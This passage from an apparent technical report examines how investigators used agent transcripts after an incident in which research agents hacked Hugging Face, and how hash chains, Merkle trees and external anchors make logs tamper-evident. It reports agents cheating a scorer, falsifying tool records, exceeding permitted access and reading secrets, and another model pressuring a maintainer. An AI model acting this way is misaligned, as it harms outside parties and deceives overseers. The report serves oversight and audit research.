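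OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer for any task, but still had to convince the scorer that they had obtained it legitimately. METR's explanation is better supported because it accounts for why agents kept going when they already had answers. It is still uncertain because METR did not have time to inspect the classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

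The reasoning also showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. An event log could have shown that no agent sent a warning, but not that a few had considered sending one.

OpenAI also used transcripts to look for causes in training. Its researchers reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier runs, which was possible only because the company still had those records. They found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In some cases the training process had rewarded this behaviour. These are system causes in Ezell and colleagues' terms, and the evidence for them came from runs that nobody had treated as incidents at the time.

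One contextual cause showed up in much simpler records. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI could find this pattern by comparing a table of test results with the messages, without interpreting any agent's reasoning.

Neither report bases a main finding on timings, memory use or similar debugging data. But the transcripts came from research runs, and developers are usually the ones who read those records. A company that sorted its records by who reads them would therefore have put its most important evidence with the debug traces.

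### What it took to read the transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit, at the end of July, they had about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find important runs but makes it hard to tell what is missing.

METR tested the first set of transcripts by taking a random sample of messages from the message board and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It found the writers of only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face, and a more careful search by OpenAI raised this to six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The first set of transcripts therefore covered only a minority of the attack.

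For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR traced another 100 messages, this time on any subject. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely writer for six more, leaving one unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages. That is slightly too strong for a sample of 100, which is also compatible with a true figure of about 95 per cent, but the coverage is far better than in the first selection.

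This test worked because the agents' message board was a second record of the same activity, outside the harness's own record. With the transcripts alone, METR could not have known how many agents were missing. The fuller set also changed METR's findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

Most transcripts in even the final set lacked a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset and erased recent history. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what these agents did after they found the board. In one reset case, an agent's reasoning mentions finding messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Some transcripts also ended too early.

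The transcripts also omitted the time of each action. They gave only an approximate start and end for the whole run, and OpenAI said that recovering the times in between would take too long and too much computing power. METR instead looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, such as in a web server's reply, and estimated the times of the actions between those moments.

METR checked the method by hiding about 139,000 of the known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The method was weakest near the start and end of a run. METR adds that agents often saw the time through internet access they were not supposed to have, so a properly isolated agent would have been harder to study.

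These errors have little effect on the account of the attack's general course, but they make it harder to tell which agent did something first. For example, METR could not be sure whether some agents had falsified tool records before the agent that made the technique popular. A time stamp for each tool call is one of the easiest fields to record in an event log, and it would have saved the investigators a great deal of work.

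Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could read only a tiny part of them. They had AI agents search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

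The searching agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR did not catch the model lying, but says it might have missed lies.

Small disagreements between the two reports may have similar causes. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing, and neither report explains the difference.

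An event log with structured fields for the agent, time, tool and destination would have made some of this work more reliable. METR could have counted many actions with ordinary database queries and used models mainly to interpret the reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same advantage in their much smaller comparison of text searches and field queries.

### False entries in the transcripts

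At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of METR's set, contained falsified tool records that misstated which command had run or what it had returned. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some known cases and subtler falsification might leave no sign.

The agents seem to have been trying to fool software, and METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. Many agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

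OpenAI also mentions attempts to tamper with message logs and outputs, but states that none it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR, however, reports false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Whether the two statements conflict depends on which logs OpenAI means.

OpenAI's statement and METR's findings could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate record, created somewhere the agents could not reach, or if OpenAI meant only that agents never changed entries after the system had written them. METR agrees on that last point, since it found many attempts to edit old entries but none that succeeded. But if the monitors read the same transcripts as METR, OpenAI's statement is hard to defend, because those transcripts gave false accounts of some tool calls.

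Neither report says whether the logs are the same. METR guessed that a scorer, if there had been one, would have read the kind of transcript METR had, which makes a conflict somewhat more likely. OpenAI could probably settle this by naming the logs. Until then, METR's finding deserves more weight on this point because it includes a count and examples.

The falsified entries show that a tool's reported result can be false even if the system stores it perfectly and protects it from every later change. In the table for Zhao's e-mail, the executed action in the log would then differ from what the harness actually ran. Comparing that entry with the mail server's record might reveal the discrepancy, but only if the agent had no control over that record.

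Parts of the transcript helped expose the false entries, because the agents had to take visible steps to prepare a falsification and often discussed it openly in their reasoning. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. A log without the chain of thought would have kept the false tool results but lost some of the clearest evidence that they were false. This is a strong reason to keep the reasoning of agents that can alter their own surroundings, though future agents may discuss falsification less openly.

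### Running the incident again

Records show what an agent did, but investigators often also want to know what it would have done under other conditions. They can try to find out by replaying the incident, running the model again in the same situation or with a deliberate change. According to Ezell and colleagues, this requires the complete inputs, the exact version of the model and its surrounding system, the same computing environment, and settings such as the random seed, a number that controls the element of chance in a model's output. Investigators also need access to the model, and in serious cases perhaps to its internal workings.

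METR had no access to the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable safety measure after such an attack, but it meant nobody could test METR's explanations on the model responsible.

Replaying the whole incident would have been difficult even with access to the model. About 1,200 agents had influenced each other over several days, partly through chance discoveries, and the live website they targeted has since been repaired by its owners. Investigators of an incident like this could replay selected moments, such as when an agent first saw the message board, but would have to rely on records for the overall course of events.

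OpenAI ran two more limited kinds of test. In one, it ran stored transcripts through "auto-review", a safeguard in which a second model checks risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, the safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This method needs only transcripts, so a company can use it after shutting a model down, but it cannot show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked.

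The other kind of test required running a model. OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's public products. If that result holds up, the research set-up was an important cause of the incident. Investigators could not have learned this from the original transcripts, because all of those agents had run without the production safeguards.

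The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used replay to investigate an incident in its own testing. During a July 2026 test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute replayed the scenario with an added statement that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

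Replays can also mislead investigators. A model that recognises the replay as a test may behave better than it did in the incident. A newer version may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the incident, so its behaviour is weak evidence about why the earlier version acted as it did.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

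To judge whether a model in such a test had reason to think its target was real, an investigator has to know what the model was told, what it could see and what was actually true. The transcript covers the first two, but the third depends on the network settings at the time, which a company may keep in a different system or overwrite when it repairs the test. Anyone planning for replay should therefore save the environment's configuration with the transcript.

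### Missing records and missed warnings

Better records would not have prevented every failure in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings. In late May, a team noticed forbidden internet access, as well as messages between agents. On 27 June, responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, yet similar tests resumed two days later.

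Axios describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says that at the time of the July repairs, its incident response leaders had not grasped the importance of the messages between agents. The problem was how staff interpreted and passed on the information, which a more detailed event log would have done little to fix.

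OpenAI's report gives the on-call staff's advice on 27 June but not the reasons for it. An investigator would also want to know who made the decision, what that person had seen, and whether anyone disagreed. Ojewale and colleagues include human approvals and waivers in their audit trail, and a decision to continue a test after a security alert probably belongs there too. According to Axios, several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, which may contain some of these details.

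From 8 to 13 July, transcripts recorded the attack as it happened, but no effective monitor was reading them. OpenAI had used automated monitoring of the chain of thought mainly for its employees' coding agents and much less for research tests. It now says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI has studied this incident closely. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, which nobody did on 27 June. Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

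Other gaps were failures to record, including the activity lost to resets and, at least in the transcripts that METR received, the time of each action. Until the repairs of early July, many research runs also shared the same Artifactory credential, so an entry under it would not by itself have identified the agent responsible.

The transcripts also did not explain why many runs ended suddenly. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but does not know. OpenAI may have the answer in its own systems. An event log with a short field recording why each run ended would have settled the question. For the resets, developers' traces might have helped too, since they usually cover crashes and restarts.

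OpenAI also preserved some evidence late. It took the compromised Artifactory server offline on 5 July and kept its storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the server's replacement. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then agents had regained administrator access to Artifactory and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. METR found no sign that an agent had succeeded in deleting or changing a message, but it could not rule this out.

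## How a log is made tamper-evident

A second copy of the agents' message board, on a machine the agents could not reach, would probably have shown whether anyone had changed it. Kent and Souppaya recommend such copies for important log entries. But a full copy takes up as much space as the original and exposes the log's private content to whoever keeps the copy. A company can instead send outsiders a 32-byte cryptographic hash, which gives them a way to check a log of any size.

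### Hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. For the word "hello" the string begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. A hash function is cryptographic if nobody can feasibly find two different documents with the same hash, as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. Anyone who keeps a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

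Hashing each log entry separately would do little to reveal tampering. Someone could edit an entry and replace its hash, or delete both without changing the rest of the log.

### A chain of four events

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The example below uses the e-mail that Zhao's imaginary agent sent to the press, with invented hashes of four characters:

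| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes an e-mail to press@example.net | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The authorisation server finds no grant for it | 7c1e | 52b9 |
| 3 | The harness runs the e-mail command | 52b9 | e04a |
| 4 | The mail gateway delivers the e-mail | e04a | 1d83 |

Suppose someone at the firm wants the e-mail to look authorised and changes entry 2 to "finds a valid grant". A verifier recomputes the hashes from the top. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives a6f0, which does not match the stored 52b9. If the editor also replaces the stored hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists 52b9 as its previous hash. The verifier can tell roughly where the change happened but cannot recover the original text.

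The editor can quickly hide the change by recomputing entries 3 and 4 too. The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues needs about 48 microseconds to record an event in a hash chain. At that speed, one computer could rebuild a chain of ten million entries in eight minutes. In the example, the rebuilt chain would be consistent, and the only sign of the edit would be a different final hash, say 9b27. Only someone who knew that the chain used to end in 1d83 could notice this. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, since entries 1 to 3 form a valid chain without entry 4.

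Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, tested a recorder for agents on personal computers by editing the third of five events directly in the database. The recorder's check detected the edit, but Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the recorder and rebuild everything, and that the current design has no defence against this.

### Signatures and checkpoints

A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the firm signs the hash 1d83, an intruder without the key can rebuild the chain but cannot sign the resulting hash, 9b27. The signature therefore protects the log against outsiders, but not against the firm, which can sign the new hash.

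To guard against tampering by the firm itself, someone outside it has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash. An auditor who received 1d83 on 6 March will reject a chain that gives 9b27 for the same four entries, even if the auditor has never seen the events before. The signature is still useful because without it the firm could accuse the auditor of inventing 1d83. The firm can still rewrite entries made after the latest checkpoint until the auditor receives the next one.

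Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, developed this idea to prove a document's date. They compare it to a laboratory notebook with sewn, numbered pages, in which nobody can easily insert a page later. In the simplest version of their scheme, a customer sends a document's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the document, but it could still sign a false date.

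Haber and Stornetta therefore linked the certificates. Each one contains data from the previous customer's request, and the service tells each customer who came next. A sceptic can ask that next customer for a certificate, then the one after, and so on. To insert a document into last month's sequence, the service would have to alter certificates that its customers already hold. It could still invent a series of customers, but the series would have to be longer than any sceptic was willing to follow.

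Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the hashes in newspapers, because libraries keep copies in many places. Surety's *Our Technology* describes a commercial service that does this weekly in *The New York Times*. Bayer and colleagues also proposed that a company could chain its own accounting records and send only the final hash for each period to an outside service. An AI developer could do the same with its event log.

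*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey in the late 1990s, describes a scheme for protecting logs on a machine that is secure at first but that an intruder may later take over. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer and uses it to compute an authentication code for each entry. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old key. Hashes can't feasibly be reversed, so an intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 can find the key for entry 1,001 but not the earlier ones. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted computer will detect the deletion at the next contact. The scheme doesn't prevent forgery by anyone who has the first key, including an owner who secretly kept a copy or whoever controls the trusted computer.

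Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) dropped the assumption that the log's keeper is ever honest. The keeper has to prove its good behaviour to outside auditors, at least one of whom must be trustworthy. The paper stresses that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody might check it, since a keeper who knows that nobody will check the log can alter it freely. An investigation after an incident could be that check for an AI developer's log, if someone had kept the checkpoints.

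### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To show that one entry belongs to the chain, the keeper has to supply data for every entry between it and the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million events this would mean sending 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their prototype reduced this to about 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. A tree over eight events looks like this:

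```
                     root
              /                \
         H1234                  H5678
        /     \                /     \
     H12       H34          H56       H78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each event. Each value in the rows above is the hash of the two values directly below it, joined together, so the root depends on all eight events.

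Suppose that a regulator holds the root, and a company wants to prove that event 3 is in the log. The company sends event 3 and three hashes: h4, H12 and H5678. The regulator then does the following:

1. Hash event 3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4, and hash them to get H34.
3. Join H12 and H34, and hash them to get H1234.
4. Join H1234 and H5678, hash them, and compare the result with the root.

If the company has changed event 3, the result will not match. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. They reveal almost nothing about the other events, although if the content of event 4 were very predictable, the regulator could guess it and check the guess against h4.

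Doubling the number of events adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log of n events needs about log<sub>2</sub> n hashes:

| Events in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

Zhang measured the same 448 bytes at 10,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach's proofs are larger than the formula gives, partly because each also includes a path to the newest event.

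A tree can also prove that events have only been added to the end of a log. A regulator who saved the root when the log had four events has H1234. When the log reaches eight events, the company sends H5678, and the regulator joins it to H1234 and hashes the pair. If the result matches the new root, the first four events have not changed.

Without such proofs, a company could maintain two versions of its log, each of which passes every internal check, and show them to different people. Crosby and Wallach therefore want either auditors to exchange the roots they have received or the log's keeper to publish each root where everyone will see the same one.

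### Whom the reader has to trust

Depositing a hash outside the company is called anchoring. The main options differ in whom a reader has to trust, as does write-once storage, which some organisations use instead:

| Method | How it works | Whom or what the reader trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage system refuses to overwrite old entries | The equipment and whoever controls it |
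| The company's own signed hashes | The company signs each checkpoint | The company, unless others kept earlier checkpoints |
| Timestamping service | An outside service signs the hash and the time | The service |
| Transparency log | An outside operator adds the hash to a public Merkle tree | The operator, or the people who check its roots |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers adds the hash to a shared ledger | That the network keeps running and nobody can rewrite its history |

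Write-once storage can prevent some changes, while the other methods only reveal them. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography cannot stop anyone from deleting a log. Where that matters, they suggest recordable CDs or paper printouts, and mention that astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Crosby and Wallach point out that write-only appliances are secure only if they work correctly. An owner can also lose a disk, by accident or on purpose. A company can reduce these risks by combining write-once storage with outside checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach's tree suits write-once storage because its completed parts never change.

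Bindschaedler and colleagues favour blockchains for disputes between organisations. They compared the last four methods with having no anchor, and found that only a blockchain lets the two sides avoid agreeing on an intermediary beforehand. This advantage is somewhat smaller than it sounds, because a reader still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company and get the events themselves from the company or another store. Their comparison also slightly underrates transparency logs, because outsiders who compare roots can catch a dishonest operator.

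They accept that write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. A frontier developer and its regulator could easily agree on one. If the developer sent the regulator a root hash every hour, the regulator would not have to trust a third party.

A company harmed by the developer's agents is in a weaker position. Hugging Face had no reason to arrange an intermediary with OpenAI before the intrusion, and it might not want to rely on checkpoints that only a regulator held. Publishing the roots would help such a company, and a newspaper or transparency log could work as well as a blockchain.

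An anchor shows only that a record existed in a certain form by the time of anchoring (Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*). The recorded event may have happened much earlier. If several agents anchor records at once, the blockchain may also list them in a different order from the events, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.

### The Flight Recorder's design and measurements

The Flight Recorder combines a chain, trees and a blockchain. It links each event to the previous one and, after every 100 events in the standard set-up, builds a Merkle tree over the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues call each batch an epoch and link the epochs as well:

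R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> is the root of the tree for epoch t. The epoch root, R<sub>t</sub>, covers both M<sub>t</sub> and the previous epoch root. For the first epoch, 32 zero bytes replace the previous root. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch root no longer matches the root before it. The recorder sends each epoch root to a blockchain with a pointer to the previous one, but no event content.

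The team added these protections one at a time and measured each version, mainly on synthetic data: a program generated streams of up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds. The times and sizes below are for 10,000 calls:

| Version | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
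| With hash chain | 48 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 49 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchor | 48 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system uses about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. Their paper describes the totals as the amount added. The extra time hardly matters beside a model call that takes seconds. On the real coding-agent runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds. About one event in a hundred takes roughly 30 milliseconds because it completes a batch and the recorder has to prepare and sign a transaction. That figure excludes the time to send the transaction over the network.

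The detection rates come from tampering at ten positions in a synthetic log, so 90 per cent means one change went undetected. The hash chain missed changes to the final event because no later event records its hash. Merkle trees detected these changes, but only if the attacker did not also alter the stored tree.

The fork test created an alternative log with its own valid hashes, much as an owner who rebuilt the log would. Every version without an outside anchor failed to detect the fork. The team did not test the other kinds of anchor, so the results support having one but do not show that a blockchain is better than a timestamping service.

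The team estimated the cost by sending 100 transactions to a blockchain's test network and applying assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but leave less of the log exposed. At one event per second, batches of ten would leave up to ten seconds of events unprotected and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network, while batches of 1,000 would leave up to about 17 minutes unprotected and cost 23 cents.

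### When an attacker controls the logging machine

None of these methods can guarantee that entries are true if they were written after an attacker took over the logging machine. Schneier and Kelsey note that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. A hash chain protects false entries from later changes just as well as true ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit and claim to protect only entries written before the takeover.

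Schneier and Kelsey treat the frequency of checkpoints as an engineering choice. If a company expects attackers to take over a machine every minute, the machine should send its entries to a trusted computer at least that often. With a fast and reliable connection, it can send each entry as soon as it is written.

Investigators also have to work out when the takeover happened to know which log entries they can trust. Agents had been leaving messages on OpenAI's Artifactory server for almost eight weeks before responders found that the agents controlled it. If the only log had been on that server, investigators would have had to doubt every entry after the earliest plausible date of the takeover.

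The agents could have signed false log entries if the log's signing key had been among the secrets they read from OpenAI's cloud systems. A company can keep the key in hardware that signs data without revealing it, but an attacker who controls the logging machine may still be able to use that hardware to sign false entries.

Hashing would not have exposed the false tool results that METR found, because the results were already wrong when they entered the transcripts. Brömme therefore distinguishes the integrity of a record from the authenticity of its capture, and warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. The hashes would also be valid if nobody had recorded the event.

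### Signatures that wear out

A log may outlast the cryptography that protects it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The threat from quantum computers had already given companies a reason to switch to these standards. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the existing standards that quantum computers threaten and those that should replace them, including standards for digital signatures.

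If someone breaks a signature scheme, a forger can create a checkpoint today, date it 2024 and give it a valid signature. Bayer and colleagues proposed in 1992 that the owner timestamp the document and its signature together, using a newer method, before the old scheme fails. A later reader then knows the signature existed when only the key holder could have made it.

Haber and Stornetta originally suggested renewing only the timestamp certificate. They corrected this in a later paper with Bayer, because the certificate contains only the document's hash. If the hash function fails, a forger might be able to find a different document that matches the same certificate.

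Checkpoints printed in a newspaper or kept in a regulator's files can be dated without a signature, though they still depend on the hash function. An AI developer that relies on signed checkpoints should renew them before it retires the old signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, which would be a convenient time to renew checkpoints.

### Sealing traces and transcripts

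Event logs suit these methods because their fields are stable and they include every event of the chosen types. A hash depends on the exact bytes, so Brömme warns that two systems may compute different hashes for the same event if they write its fields in a different order. The Flight Recorder avoids this with an encoding that allows only one way to write each event. Debug traces are harder to protect this way because developers often change their formats, and tools may merge or convert old traces to save space. Each harmless change would look like tampering, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

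If a company keeps the trace of one request in a hundred and puts only those traces in a hash chain, the chain will be valid, but a reader cannot tell whether a missing trace was dropped by sampling or removed by somebody before hashing. A fixed rule, such as keeping the trace of every request whose number ends in 00, would make removals detectable, but anyone who knew the rule could avoid having a particular request traced.

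Deletion is easier to accommodate, because a Merkle tree can keep the hashes after the company deletes the content. Crosby and Wallach also let the log's users mark events as important. The tree carries these marks upwards, so the log's keeper can later prove that it deleted only unmarked events. A company could use this to delete routine traces and keep those connected with an incident, if it marked the incident traces when it wrote them. Once a trace is deleted, its hash is of little use because there is nothing left to check.

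Hashing traces in batches is a compromise that takes little computation or storage. The company closes the trace file every few minutes, hashes it and records the hash as an entry in the event log, so the log's checkpoints protect the trace too. Each hash adds 32 bytes, and an ordinary processor can hash hundreds of megabytes a second. Developers can still convert or shorten working copies as long as the original file survives. However, a reader needs the whole file to check the hash, so removing even one password from it would make the check fail. The company can solve this by splitting the file into sections and building a Merkle tree over them, which lets it disclose one section with a short inclusion proof.

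Most traces are probably not worth even this much effort, but transcripts are. Hashes for all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR studied would take up about 42 kilobytes, and a single root over them only 32 bytes. If OpenAI had deposited that root with an outsider in July, METR could have checked in August whether the transcripts had changed since. With a sealed list of the runs, METR would also have known how many transcripts to ask for.

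Brömme recommends anchoring routine messages in periodic batches, and high-impact events such as approvals, privilege changes and external tool calls immediately or individually. Transcripts of long runs should also go into batches every few minutes, because if the company waits until the end, an agent that gains control of the logging machine halfway through can rewrite everything recorded before then.

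## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

A hash chain covers only the entries added to it. If a harness omits every third e-mail from the log, the remaining entries still link correctly, and the log passes the same checks as a full one. Its entries are unchanged, so it has integrity, but it lacks completeness because some events have no entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their Flight Recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

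Zhao points out that financial auditors check separately that recorded transactions happened and that the books include every transaction. For the second check, they start with evidence from outside the books, such as confirmations from third parties, because nobody can find a missing sale by studying the accounts that omit it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework Zhao's paper builds on, grades the protection of an agent's records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident records. Even a signed log, the highest level, could omit half of what the agent did.

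### Four e-mails in March

Zhao calls a claim auditable only if the auditor can obtain the records and four things are fixed before anyone reads them: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's imaginary firm states that "a person approves every external email", but nobody can check this because the firm hasn't specified the policy, the period or the records needed.

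The firm's statement then becomes narrower: every e-mail with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of the policy. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one of these e-mails broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
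- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every such e-mail, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The agent's configuration lets it e-mail any address and includes an approval step. On that evidence alone the claim is undecidable, since a configuration shows what an agent could do but not what it did. The auditor has to compare three logs from March:

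| E-mail | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names a grant | A user approved that grant for this recipient and attachment | Delivered | Complied |
| Second, to the press | Chat confirmation only | Complete, with no grant | Delivered | Violated the policy |
| Third | No grant and no identifier | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
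| Fourth | No entry | No grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The second e-mail is enough to contradict the claim. For the third e-mail, the lost log may have recorded a grant, so it would be wrong to report a violation, although losing the log is itself a failure.

The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes every check, but it has entries for only three of the four e-mails the gateway recorded. Without the gateway's record, the auditor would have had no reason to look for a fourth. The agent may have sent that e-mail by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway could have settled this by recording which program sent the message.

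### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited party can never support such a claim. The audited party here is the agent and the team that runs it. In Zhao's model, this party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter its records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The proof compares two possible histories:

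1. In the first, the agent sends e-mails a and b, both with valid grants, and logs them. The claim is true.
2. In the second, the agent also sends e-mail c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints.
4. A rule that reads only this log must therefore return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
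5. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

Depositing checkpoints with an outsider doesn't reveal that e-mail c is missing, because it was never entered in the log. Similarly, if only the agent's own software records approvals, the same records could exist even if nobody approved anything.

The argument fails if every e-mail must pass through an independent gateway, because the gateway's log would differ between the two histories. Supporting a claim is therefore much harder than contradicting it, because it requires records that would have revealed any violation, whereas a single violation can contradict the claim.

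Agents sometimes invent log entries, which the model doesn't allow for. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating past the scorer, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. The possibility of invented entries makes the audited party's log even weaker evidence, because more histories could have produced the same log. An auditor should therefore be careful about using the agent's entries alone to contradict a claim.

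A more serious objection is that auditors rarely demand certainty. Zhao leaves out sampling and the question of how large an error must be to matter, both part of an ordinary audit. A log from a careful firm is some evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show how often the firm omits events, so an auditor with only the log cannot tell how strong that evidence is.

### The records that harnesses keep

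In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for independent records in sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote the log and, in one case, also computed its checksum. The other thirteen had no such log.

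Language models did this audit, quoting the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company also found no independent record in any framework and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. No person checked this particular finding. The study excluded products without public source code, so developers' internal systems may be better.

The team then tested what a harness's own hash chain can detect. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never produced, which reported that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

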